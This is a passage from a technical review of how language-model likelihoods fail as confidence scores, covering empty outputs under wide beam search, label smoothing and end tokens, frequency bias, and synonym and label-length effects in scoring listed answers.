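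They tested the link between short outputs and wide beams on a Russian–English model. Widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 cut its BLEU from 24.9 to 3.7 and left 37.3% of the outputs empty. When they added a fixed bonus for every word, tuned on a small set of translations, the same widening cut BLEU only from 26.5 to 25.7. Length normalisation worked almost as well. Short outputs therefore caused most of the damage from wide beams in this model, but the test does not show why the model gave stopping too high a probability.

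Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, traced the problem to training. They found that a model for suggesting chat replies favoured short ones even after training on billions of examples. Training compares the right token with its alternatives at each position, but it never compares a whole correct reply with a whole short, wrong one. The model can therefore do well at the position where the two replies diverge and still give the wrong reply a higher total probability.

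They looked for this pattern among the wrong replies of two models, one trained on Reddit comments and one on film subtitles. In 27% of the first model's errors and 21% of the second's, the model gave the correct token the higher probability where the two replies first differed, but gave the wrong reply the higher likelihood overall. The search rarely caused the errors, since the correct reply had the lower likelihood in more than 98% of them. The pattern was more common among long replies, but it does not explain most of the errors.

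Sountsov and Sarawagi isolated the cause better in a second experiment, using artificial data in which one long sequence appeared 54% of the time and a single-token sequence 40%. A token-by-token model ranked the two correctly when trained without regularisation, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. With enough regularisation, it ranked the short sequence first, and the longer the other sequence was, the less regularisation this took. The bias therefore appears when training falls short of the optimum. Multiplying token probabilities does not cause it by itself, as the theory of log loss predicts.

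### Label smoothing and the shared end token

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, asked why training does not drive the probability of an immediate stop towards zero. They had removed every pair with an empty side from their German–English training data, so the model was never trained on an empty translation. Yet a very wide beam search (beam width 512) returned an empty translation for 52.5% of 200 German test sentences. They found two causes.

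One is label smoothing, a common training technique meant to prevent overconfidence. In place of a target probability of 1 for the correct token, the model aims for about 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. This costs a long text a little at every token. Shi and colleagues work through the example of a 20-word translation from German, using average log-probabilities from their models:

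| Training | 20-word translation | Empty translation |
|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | 20 × −0.40 = −8.0 | −8.94 |
| With label smoothing | 20 × −0.51 = −10.2 | −9.41 |

Without smoothing, the real translation is about 2.6 times as probable as the empty one, but with smoothing the empty one is about 2.2 times as probable as the real one, even though smoothing lowers the probability of both. Removing smoothing does not fully solve the problem, because at the same average of −0.40 per token, a translation of 23 tokens scores −9.2, which is still lower than the empty output's score. In the experiment, training without label smoothing reduced the empty outputs only from 52.5% to 43.0%.

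Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, derived the size of the penalty that label smoothing puts on longer outputs. A perfectly trained model with the usual settings loses 0.105 in log-probability at each token, so no output of more than 121 tokens can score higher than the empty one, whatever the source text. Their measurements also show that smoothing is only part of the cause. When they widened the beam from 4 to 200, an English–German model lost 2.8 BLEU points with smoothing and 2.1 without it.

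Liang and colleagues also checked the likelihoods by adding up the probabilities of the 200 best outputs for each sentence and comparing the total with how often the human translation was among them. In English–German, the human translation was among them 13.6% of the time. The 200 outputs had a total probability of 3.1% under the model trained with smoothing and 9.7% under the model trained without it. Smoothing, which is meant to curb overconfidence, had made the likelihoods of whole texts far too low.

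The other cause Shi and colleagues found is that every text ends with the same token, whatever its length. To compute a token's probability, the model compares its internal state with a stored list of numbers for that token. The list for the end token has to produce a high probability after 5 words in one sentence and after 30 in another. This makes it hard for the model to give the end token a probability close to zero at the first position, especially when the length of the translation is difficult to predict.

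They tested this in two ways. First, they removed sentence pairs with unusual length combinations from the English–German data, which made lengths more predictable. Keeping the most frequent 75% of target lengths for each source length cut the share of empty outputs from 42.5% to 20.0%, and keeping only 50% cut it to 1.0%. Second, using the full data, they gave each length its own end token, so that a five-word translation ended in a different token from a six-word one. This cut the share of empty outputs from 52.5% to 2.5% when translating from German to English.

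This is the strongest evidence for any single cause, but the new end tokens were also exempt from label smoothing, so two things changed at once. The exemption can hardly explain most of the effect, because 43.0% of the outputs were still empty when smoothing was removed altogether. Even with separate end tokens, the translations were only 74% as long as the human ones.

### A bad mode without a modelling error

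Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model can have a bad mode, whereas the explanations above all assume that an empty mode means the model is wrong. (MAP, or maximum a posteriori, here means choosing the most probable output.) Suppose that 1% of the training outputs for some prompt are empty by mistake, and the other 99% are spread evenly over 1,000 good wordings. Each good wording then has a probability of only 0.099%, so the empty output is the most probable. A model that copies these frequencies exactly has an empty mode, yet 99% of the texts sampled from it are good.

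If a share ε of the outputs is one particular bad text and the rest are spread evenly over N good ones, the bad text is the mode whenever ε is above 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 good wordings, 0.1% is enough. Longer texts have many more good versions, so the threshold is lower. For a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions and ten possible bad outputs, Yoshida and colleagues put it at 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰, and no realistic amount of data cleaning would bring the share of bad outputs below that. Any text that recurs word for word, such as a source sentence copied without translation, can become the mode, just as the empty output can.

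The mode can be much better than a typical output if the errors in the data are varied, and much worse if they are repetitive. For example, if every word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake, a typical sample has about ten mistakes. The mode has none, because at each position the correct spelling is more probable than any particular misspelling.

Yoshida and colleagues then found exact modes for three versions of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions from a public collection. Two of the versions, Alpaca and Guanaco, were trained further to follow instructions and to chat.

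| Model | Empty modes | Average probability of an empty output (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base model) | 70.7% | 0.00011 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 0.000018 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 0.0000025 |

Some of the other modes had different flaws. LLaMA's modes often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's often copied part of it, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 prompts. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode were requests for a single fact, where the probability is split among only a few good wordings.

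The argument proves that bad modes can arise without modelling error, but not that these ones did. Shi and colleagues' training data had no empty translations, so a model that matched it perfectly would have had no empty modes. Yoshida and colleagues trained a smaller model on clean short stories, found that 28.7% of its modes were empty, and themselves attributed those empty modes to model error. Both causes probably contribute, and both get worse as the number of acceptable outputs grows.

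Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, tested the effect of that number. They trained the same kind of network, without label smoothing, for translation and for grammar correction, a task in which human answers vary much less. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply. Grammar correction quality levelled off at a width of about 10 and did not drop, and above that width beam search found the mode for every sentence. The most probable correction had 40% of the probability on average. The experiment supports the idea that bad modes come with open-ended tasks, but it does not show which explanation is right, because the length of a corrected sentence is also much easier to predict than that of a translation, so the shared end token would do less harm in grammar correction too.

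### What a bad mode means for a confidence score

An exact search returns the highest-scoring text out of an astronomical number, so it will find any text whose score is too high. Users seldom see such texts. At a probability of 0.00011, LLaMA would produce an empty reply about once in 9,000 samples. More generally, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a random sample is almost never the most probable text. Even if the most probable word had a probability of 0.45 at every step, only about one sample in 9 million would have that word at each of the first 20 steps.

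Exact search shows that a model's highest-scoring text can be very bad, but likelihoods may still help tell right from wrong among the answers the model normally gives. That depends on how the scores of those answers compare with one another, and finding only the top-scoring output reveals almost nothing about this. For every question, a model could give an empty output the highest likelihood and still score all its correct sampled answers above its incorrect ones.

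The results are another reason not to compare the raw likelihoods of texts of different lengths. The evidence is much more favourable to comparing texts of equal length. It includes Stahlberg and Byrne's result at the length of the human translation. Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable translations of exactly 12 tokens, and nearly all of them were fluent and relevant. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable output of any length was empty, but the most probable 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." When texts differ in length, length normalisation can overcorrect and favour long answers.

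### Wide beams and likely outputs in current models

The translation models in these exact-search results predate the current generation of language models, and LLaMA-7B is tiny by today's standards. Nobody seems to have published exact modes for a leading model of 2025 or 2026. The search needs the probability of every token at every step, which companies rarely provide for their closed models, and long answers make it very slow. We therefore don't know whether a current assistant's most likely reply is ever empty. The fall from 70.7% to 7.7% between LLaMA and Guanaco suggests that training on complete replies makes empty outputs less likely to be the mode.

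The old problem with beam search has become milder in translation. *Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited the 2017 list of translation challenges using systems built on Llama 2, and concluded that the beam search challenge may no longer apply. A beam of 5 scored 41.6 BLEU, against 39.2 for low-temperature sampling, and the gap was smaller on a measure of meaning. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), about half of the languages gained from a wider beam of 7. Neither result is much evidence about the most likely output, because beams this narrow also worked in 2017.

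The question matters less in practice than it once did for open-ended text, because most systems now sample, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) reports that always choosing the most probable continuation still tends to produce repetitive, unnatural text.

More recently, *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether likelihood can guide a model's reasoning. The study ran a beam search over whole reasoning steps, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 5,975 questions. At each step, the search generated up to 16 candidates and kept the four with the highest average log-probability. Compared with no selection, this changed accuracy by about 0.1 points for Qwen and lowered it by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. The Llama figure is uncertain because the standard error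 in that setting was 3.4 points. When a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps scored the candidates instead, accuracy rose for all three models, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

Dalal and colleagues attribute the result to selection among noisy scores. The highest-scoring wrong candidate is likely to have a score that is too high by chance, and this error grows with the number of candidates. In their simplified model, with one right candidate among 16, the right one needs a lead of about 2.3 standard deviations of the noise for the search to help. Since the score was an average per token, the bias towards short texts cannot be the main reason for the failure. A wider pool requires a more accurate score, and exact search is the extreme case because its pool contains every possible text.

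Favouring likely outputs has worked better in other research. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du sample a base model's answers from a sharpened distribution, which they make by raising whole-text probabilities to a power, as Braverman and colleagues do in their correction for drift. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each token choice separately, as *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. Karan and Du's method, which samples from the sharpened distribution only approximately, matched and sometimes beat the single-answer accuracy of a model trained with reinforcement learning, without any further training of the base model. Favouring likely answers could not have helped like this unless likelihood was related to correctness.

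In power sampling, a higher power moves the samples closer to the mode and its faults. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) addresses cases in which power sampling fails, and cites evidence that repeated answers can settle on a stable but wrong consensus. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that correct responses tend to have higher likelihoods, but that how much selecting for likelihood improves accuracy depends on the base model and the task.

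## Word counts: does the model favour frequent words?

If a language model gives frequent words too much probability, an answer with an unusual name or technical term will get too low a likelihood, even when it is right. Researchers have looked for this bias by comparing how often words occur in human text and in model output. The results depend heavily on the method used to choose words from the model's probabilities.

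### Sampling and beam search give different counts

*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) tested a translation model on 300,000 sentences from its English–French training data. The model translated them once with beam search of width 5 and once by sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. Beam search produced too many frequent words and too few rare ones. The sampled translations used words about as often as the human translations did, except for extremely rare words. Later papers cite the study for the broader claim that models favour frequent vocabulary.

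In a second experiment, they set the frequencies themselves. They picked ten words that each occurred 3,000 to 7,000 times in the training data and chose two substitutes for each. They replaced every occurrence with one substitute or the other at a fixed rate, and trained a new model on the altered text. Sampling from this model closely reproduced the rate at every setting, while beam search overused the more common substitute.

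This is what we would expect if the model's probabilities were accurate. If the common substitute is used 70% of the time, an accurate model gives it a probability of 0.7. Sampling then produces it 70% of the time, but a program that searches for the most probable output will pick it almost every time. The experiments therefore show that the bias came mainly from choosing the most probable output. They do not show that the model gave frequent words too much probability, except at the expense of very rare ones.

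The finding still matters for confidence scores, because ranking answers by likelihood has the same effect as searching for the most probable one. If translators use one synonym 70% of the time and a rarer one 30%, a model with accurate probabilities will rank the common one first, although both are correct.

Matching word counts is also a weak test. Suppose translators use word A in one sentence and word B in another. A model that gives A a probability of 0.1 in the first sentence and 0.9 in the second, with the rest going to B, will be wrong nine times out of ten, yet it will produce each word half the time overall, just as the translators did. Accurate probabilities must produce the right totals, so comparing counts can reveal a fault, but it can't establish that the model's confidence in any one answer is right.

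Most systems now sample, but some sampling methods also exclude rarer words. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) found that, with k = 10, GPT-2 small would exclude 55.5% of the content-word tokens that human authors chose in a set of books, compared with 14.7% of function-word tokens (such as "the" or "of"). *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that model-written text had less variety in rare and specialised words than human text in all nine datasets it examined. In eight of the nine, however, the models used the core vocabulary more evenly than people did, so they were not simply overusing the most common words.

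### Whole translations and copied sentences

Ott and colleagues also tested the probabilities of whole translations and found that the model spread its probability over very many of them. Even 10,000 samples per sentence covered only 24.9% of the model's probability on average, and the five translations from a narrow beam search covered 14.6%. Even a good translation therefore normally had a low likelihood.

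Ott and colleagues tested whether the probabilities were the right size. For each sentence, they added up the probabilities of the 200 translations found by a wide beam search, then compared the total with how often the human translation was among the 200. The two agreed closely. Ott and colleagues had trained their model with plain log loss. In a similar test, Liang and colleagues later found totals that were too low, especially for a model trained with label smoothing. This kind of test is better evidence of calibration than word counts are, because it compares the model's probabilities with what translators wrote for the same sentences. But it checks only the total for 200 translations, so errors in the individual probabilities can cancel out.

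Other comparisons suggest that such errors occurred. Two human translations of the same sentence into French had an average BLEU overlap of 44.5, while two translations sampled from the model had only 28.6, so the samples varied more. Ott and colleagues conclude that the model spread its probability too widely and often gave individual translations too little. They found the same pattern in models trained on data with a known share of copied sentences. When that share was small, the models produced too few exact copies, but partial copies made up the difference.

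The training data was also faulty, because in 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs the supposed translation was mostly a copy of the source sentence. The model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, roughly equal to the true rate of copying, but after three copied words it gave each further copied word a probability close to 1. A complete copy could therefore be more probable than any single good translation and turn up mainly in wide beams, as empty outputs do.

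The researchers took clean English–German data, replaced some of the translations with copies of the source sentences, and trained models on the result. With 1% copies, translation quality at a beam width of 20 fell by 3.3 BLEU points. With 10%, it fell by more than half for every search method except greedy search. Filtering the training data and discarding outputs that overlapped too much with the source each greatly reduced the problem. Likelihood could not have been used to detect it, because copies of one test sentence had extremely high likelihoods despite extremely low BLEU scores.

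### Rare words in the probabilities themselves

The exception for very rare words matters because names and technical terms are often rare. More data seems to help. In the rarest group of words, Ott and colleagues found a shortfall of nearly 1.5% with a small English–German dataset, but only 0.4% with an English–French one about 100 times as large. These figures come from beam search, which may account for part of the shortfall.

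*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) tested models trained on text from artificial languages in which the true probability of every sentence was known. The models gave sentences of the language too little probability, with larger errors for rarer sentences, and tended to give too much to rare, ill-formed sentences. This fault in the probabilities makes them a worse confidence measure because it narrows the gap between unusual but valid text and errors.

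Nobody knows the true probabilities for English, so Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared models with simple statistics. Using more than 1,400 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, they tried to predict the log-probability a model gave a word from the word's overall frequency, its frequency after the four preceding words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. Overall frequency still had an effect after they controlled for the other two, though a smaller one in larger models. They conclude that models put too much weight on overall frequency.

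That conclusion goes a little too far, because their standard of comparison is a count of five-word sequences, not what people actually wrote next. When a five-word sequence is too rare to count reliably, as many are, a good predictor would make some use of overall word frequency.

Models seem to rely more on word frequency when they are uncertain. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, identified units in a network's last layer that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. In a 410-million-parameter model, less certain predictions were closer to the overall token frequencies. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) links word frequency to a set of fixed parameters in the output layers of BERT and GPT-2. When a model has no other information, predicting the overall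 frequencies gives the lowest expected log loss, so this preference for frequent words can be well calibrated.

Average confidence by word frequency is hard to interpret without accuracy figures, because frequent tokens are often easier to predict. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that average confidence rises from 0.68 for the rarest group of tokens to 0.88 for the most frequent in LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

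*On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) compared confidence with accuracy. The average gap between the two was 1.39 percentage points when an English–German model predicted each token from the human translation so far, and 15.83 points when it predicted from its own output. Rarer tokens were over-represented among both overconfident and underconfident predictions. In Chinese–English translation, for example, tokens outside the 3,000 most frequent made up 12.4% of all tokens but 22.7% of the overconfident ones.

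Wang and colleagues sorted predictions into bins by confidence and labelled every token in a bin overconfident if the bin as a whole was. Their result shows only that rare tokens fall more often into badly calibrated ranges of confidence, not whether a rare token is less likely to be right than a frequent one with the same confidence. They also marked tokens against a single human translation, which counts some valid synonyms as errors.

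### Comparing models with people's next-word guesses

Another way to test the probabilities is to ask many people to continue the same text. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used 2,687 beginnings of English passages, each with next-word guesses from about 40 people. They measured the distance between two sets of guesses on a scale from 0 (the same words in the same proportions) to 1 (no words in common).

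On average, GPT-2's predictions were 0.64 away from the human guesses, compared with 0.61 for the much larger BLOOM and 0.76 for ChatGPT. Two halves of the human group were 0.42 apart, largely because small groups differ by chance, so 0.42 is the realistic target for a model. GPT-2 did worst where the text allowed many continuations. Yet its ECE was only 0.02 when the word in the original passage counted as correct, compared with 0.14 for the human guesses. ECE depends only on the top word, so a model can seem better calibrated than people even when the rest of its distribution is wrong.

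Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 sentence beginnings with at least 100 human answers each. The best-fitting model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75% of people gave. The study counted only the first token of each word, which can only raise the model's probability, so the gap for whole words is at least this large. Part of the gap may come from the task, since people asked to guess probably choose the obvious word more often than writers do.

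In the same study, model probabilities had a weak rank correlation of 0.19 with overall word frequency, while human answers had almost none (0.01). Larger models matched people better and relied less on common word sequences.

### When the right answer is improbable text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 was much more accurate when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even in tasks with only one correct answer, where its probability should make no difference. When decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, GPT-4 got 51% of messages right if the answer was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable one. When reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

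The errors could be very fluent. GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the message used a shift of 12 letters. It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is much more common online. A fluent wrong answer may well have a higher likelihood than a correct but odd one. However, the experiments measured accuracy, so they do not show how confident the model was in its errors.

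Frequency can distort a model's probabilities even when the text determines the correct ones. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that the choice and order of words and the frequency of the numbers all strongly affected the probabilities models gave.

Training for reasoning reduces the effect on accuracy but did not remove it in OpenAI's o1 (2024). In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues report that o1 decoded 47% of messages in the least probable group and 92% in the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the right answer was improbable. Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so these accuracies are weak evidence about current systems.

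McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. o1 may favour probable strings when generating text, as other models do, and it may also favour lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) provides some informal evidence for the second. When working on ciphers, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B often questioned their answers because the output "does not make sense in English". R1 succeeded at decoding a message but failed at encoding one, where the right answer is a string of nonsense.

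### Famous names and confidence in wrong answers

Facts and names differ in frequency just as words do. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models were unreliable on less popular facts, though larger models recalled more of them. Lower accuracy on these facts would not harm calibration if confidence fell with it.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested this on about 26,000 questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They took the average token probability of an answer as its confidence. Since they did not have the models' training data, they counted the Wikipedia documents that mention both the answer and the subject of the question. Among wrong answers on films and songs, confidence rose with this count in all six models (correlations between 0.14 and 0.66). For birthplaces,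 where nearly all the counts were tiny, confidence was almost unrelated to the count.

They also report that wrong answers tend to be more famous than the right ones, or more closely associated with the subject. They measured fame by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a person or place, and the results were mixed. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces had a median of 186 editions, against 75 for the correct places, but its wrong film directors had a median of 5, against 21 for the correct ones.

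In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept each question and its right answer fixed and varied the popularity of the three wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views. The table shows accuracy on 874 questions that require several facts.

| Model | Random wrong options | Wrong options all more popular than the right one | Wrong options all less popular |
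|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The two stronger models scored 6 to 7 points lower when the wrong options were famous, but the two small ones did no worse. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name with little connection to the question can be easy to rule out. Their headline result, a correlation of −0.89 between being right and choosing a popular option, is much less informative than the table, because any error counts as a popular choice when every wrong option is more popular than the right one.

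The study's data on confidence are more useful. Across 22 open models, average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option was obscure or famous. Accuracy fell from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for famous ones. Much of that fall comes from the study's design, because most of the right answers are obscure. But the models were about as confident in their famous choices, nearly all of which were wrong, as in their obscure ones, almost half of which were right.

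When a model is wrong about an obscure fact, its other top candidates often don't include the right answer either. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines wrong answers that models rated at least 0.95 probable. On questions about little-known subjects, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 42 for Mistral-7B and 16 for Qwen-8B. For well-known subjects, that token ranked much nearer the top.

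Stated confidence can fail in the same way. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the Amazon products that models recommended were in the catalogue. Among users with the most popular target products, 52.1% of Mistral's recommendations were in the catalogue, compared with only 28.2% among users with the least popular. Claude's share fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. Average stated confidence hardly changed between the two groups.

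Frequency data can correct some of these errors. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right from its confidence and the count of shared Wikipedia documents, which raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. The same network with confidence alone cut the ECE just as much, from 0.36 to 0.05, but left the AUROC at 0.84, so the counts added information about correctness that the token probabilities lacked. Adding the counts helped less on a type of question the network had not been trained on, raising the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.845.

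## Scoring listed answers: synonyms, common answers and label length

When a question comes with a fixed list of answers, a program can compute the likelihood of each answer as a continuation of the prompt and take the most likely one as the model's choice. Researchers use this method for multiple-choice tests and for classification, where the list holds labels such as "positive" and "negative". The model generates no text, so search and sampling cannot distort the result, and any bias must come from the likelihoods or from the way the program compares them.

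### Synonyms that split the probability

A list usually has one wording of each answer, but the model spreads its probability over all possible texts. Suppose it gives "computer" a probability of 0.3, "PC" 0.3 and a wrong answer 0.4. If "PC" is on the list and "computer" is not, the wrong answer scores highest, although the model gives the right idea a total of 0.6. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this problem after the competing wordings, or surface forms. In their main example, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are a whirlpool bath, a coffee cup, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is right, but some of its probability goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list.

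Since nobody can add up every possible wording, Holtzman and colleagues divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt from the same domain, such as "the answer is:":

score(y) = p(y | question) ÷ p(y | neutral prompt)

In an invented example, "puddle" has a probability of 0.010 after the question and "whirlpool bath" has 0.004, so "puddle" has the higher likelihood. After the neutral prompt, their probabilities are 0.0005 and 0.00001. Dividing each answer's first probability by its second gives scores of 20 for "puddle" and 400 for "whirlpool bath", so "whirlpool bath" ranks first. A rare wording has a low probability after both prompts, so the division largely cancels the effect of its rarity.

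They tested the score on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. The score was the best method, or tied for best, on 63% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on five of them.

| Test | Plain likelihood | Length-normalised | Divided by neutral-prompt probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
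| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The two losses may have occurred because the division removes an answer's general plausibility from its score. In both tests, that plausibility is evidence that the answer is right, since many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases and many wrong answers in HellaSwag are odd sentences that a program wrote.

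Dividing by the probability after a neutral prompt also lowers the scores of ideas that are common answers in general, so the gains do not show that synonyms were the problem. If the model gives one idea a probability of 0.6 after the question and 0.3 after the neutral prompt, that idea scores 2. An idea with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01 scores 20 and ranks higher, even though it is a third as likely after the question and no synonyms are involved.

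Holtzman and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of synonyms by reversing the COPA questions. They compared how probable "the bar closed" was after "it was crowded" and after "it was 3 AM", instead of comparing the two explanations as continuations of "The bar closed because". The model then scores the same words for every option, so no option loses probability to its synonyms. In one case, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of the explanation from about −16 to −20, but left that of "the bar closed" at about −12.

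They conclude that surface form competition is the main reason plain likelihood does worse than their score. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Averaged over the eight models, reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain likelihood by 0.7 points, compared with 2.9 points for the division. Reversing the questions also lowered accuracy for three models, including the largest. Some of the shortfall may arise because the reversed questions are phrased less naturally.

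### When synonyms cannot change the choice

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out a condition under which synonyms cannot matter. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all texts outside the list. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45. In general, synonyms cannot change the choice if

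1 − total probability of the listed options < p(top option) − p(second option)

When the condition fails, synonyms may or may not have changed the choice.

The analysis covered three question sets and six models, three of them base models. When the prompt contained only the question, the condition held for at most 7.3% of the questions in any setting with a base model, so synonyms could have mattered for nearly all of them. When the prompt also included lettered options and eight worked examples, the condition held for 78% to 99% of the questions. In that format the model scores only a letter, such as "D", which has hardly any synonyms.

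If competition from synonyms had been lowering accuracy, moving probability onto the listed options should have raised it. For the instruction-trained models FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, accuracy rose with the total probability of the options, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 1.00. For two base models, OPT 30B and the smaller GPT-3, accuracy tended to fall as it rose, with a correlation of −0.84 for both models on a set of exam questions. But listing the options also gives a base model a format further from ordinary text, which may be harder for it to use, so the negative correlations do not prove that synonyms were harmless in the original format.

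Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured the separate effects of the question and the options. Showing the model the options without the question raised their total probability on the exam questions from about 0% to 67%, while accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 percentage points but raised accuracy by about 12. The total probability can therefore be high merely because the model has recognised the format.

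The original claim is partly right. Synonyms do split probability, and dividing by the neutral-prompt probability raised accuracy in all of Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests with hidden options. But neither study shows how much of the gain comes from correcting for synonyms and how much from removing a preference for common answers. For the strongest models, which did best when they saw the options, the division generally lowered accuracy. The resulting ratio also isn't a confidence, because it can be far above 1 and rescaling it properly would require summing over every possible text.

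### Common labels and labels in the prompt

In an earlier study, *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-3 preferred some labels regardless of the input. They gave the model a few labelled examples followed by a new text to label. In a test on film reviews, reordering the same four examples could move a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54% to 93%.

They traced this instability to three biases. GPT-3 chose a label more often if it appeared often in the examples, came near the end of the prompt, or was a common word. With three positive examples followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative, although half were positive. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often it chose a label correlated at 0.67 with how common the label was on the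 web.

To correct for all three, Zhao and colleagues replaced the new text with an input that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. In one prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 0.618 probability of being positive, where an unbiased model would give 0.5. They then divided each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input. A review with 0.58 for positive and 0.42 for negative then scores 0.94 and 1.10, so its label changes to negative.

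The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, for example from 43.9% to 73.9% when the largest GPT-3 classified news topics with no examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues note that the correction is not calibration in the statistical sense. Their results show that a biased likelihood can still be informative. With one film-review prompt, the model called too many reviews positive at the usual threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.68 gave 94% accuracy because the model had ranked the reviews in nearly the right order.

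### Short and long labels

Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token of an answer, which doesn't help distinguish "very positive" from "very negative". Longer labels also have more token probabilities to multiply, which tends to lower their likelihood. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of length on eight classification tasks with 4 to 150 labels. Using raw likelihoods, Llama 3.1 8B chose short labels more than three times as often as they were correct, and its confidence was close to certainty in over 30% of cases. Some of those near-certain choices were presumably right, so the 30% figure does not by itself show overconfidence.

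Length normalisation introduces a different error. In the label "Business & Finance", "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", which raises the label's average score whatever the text is about. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore normalise each label's score for length, then divide it by the label's average normalised score over five content-free inputs.

They illustrate the method with a review whose author writes that a product changed his life for the better. They added an absurd label, the long opening passage of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, to the five ordinary ones. The table shows the probabilities for three of the six labels.

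| Label | Raw | Length-normalised | Divided by empty-input score | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very positive (correct) | 0.13 | 0.20 | near 0 | 0.81 |
| positive | 0.86 | 0.39 | near 0 | 0.14 |
| Dickens passage | near 0 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

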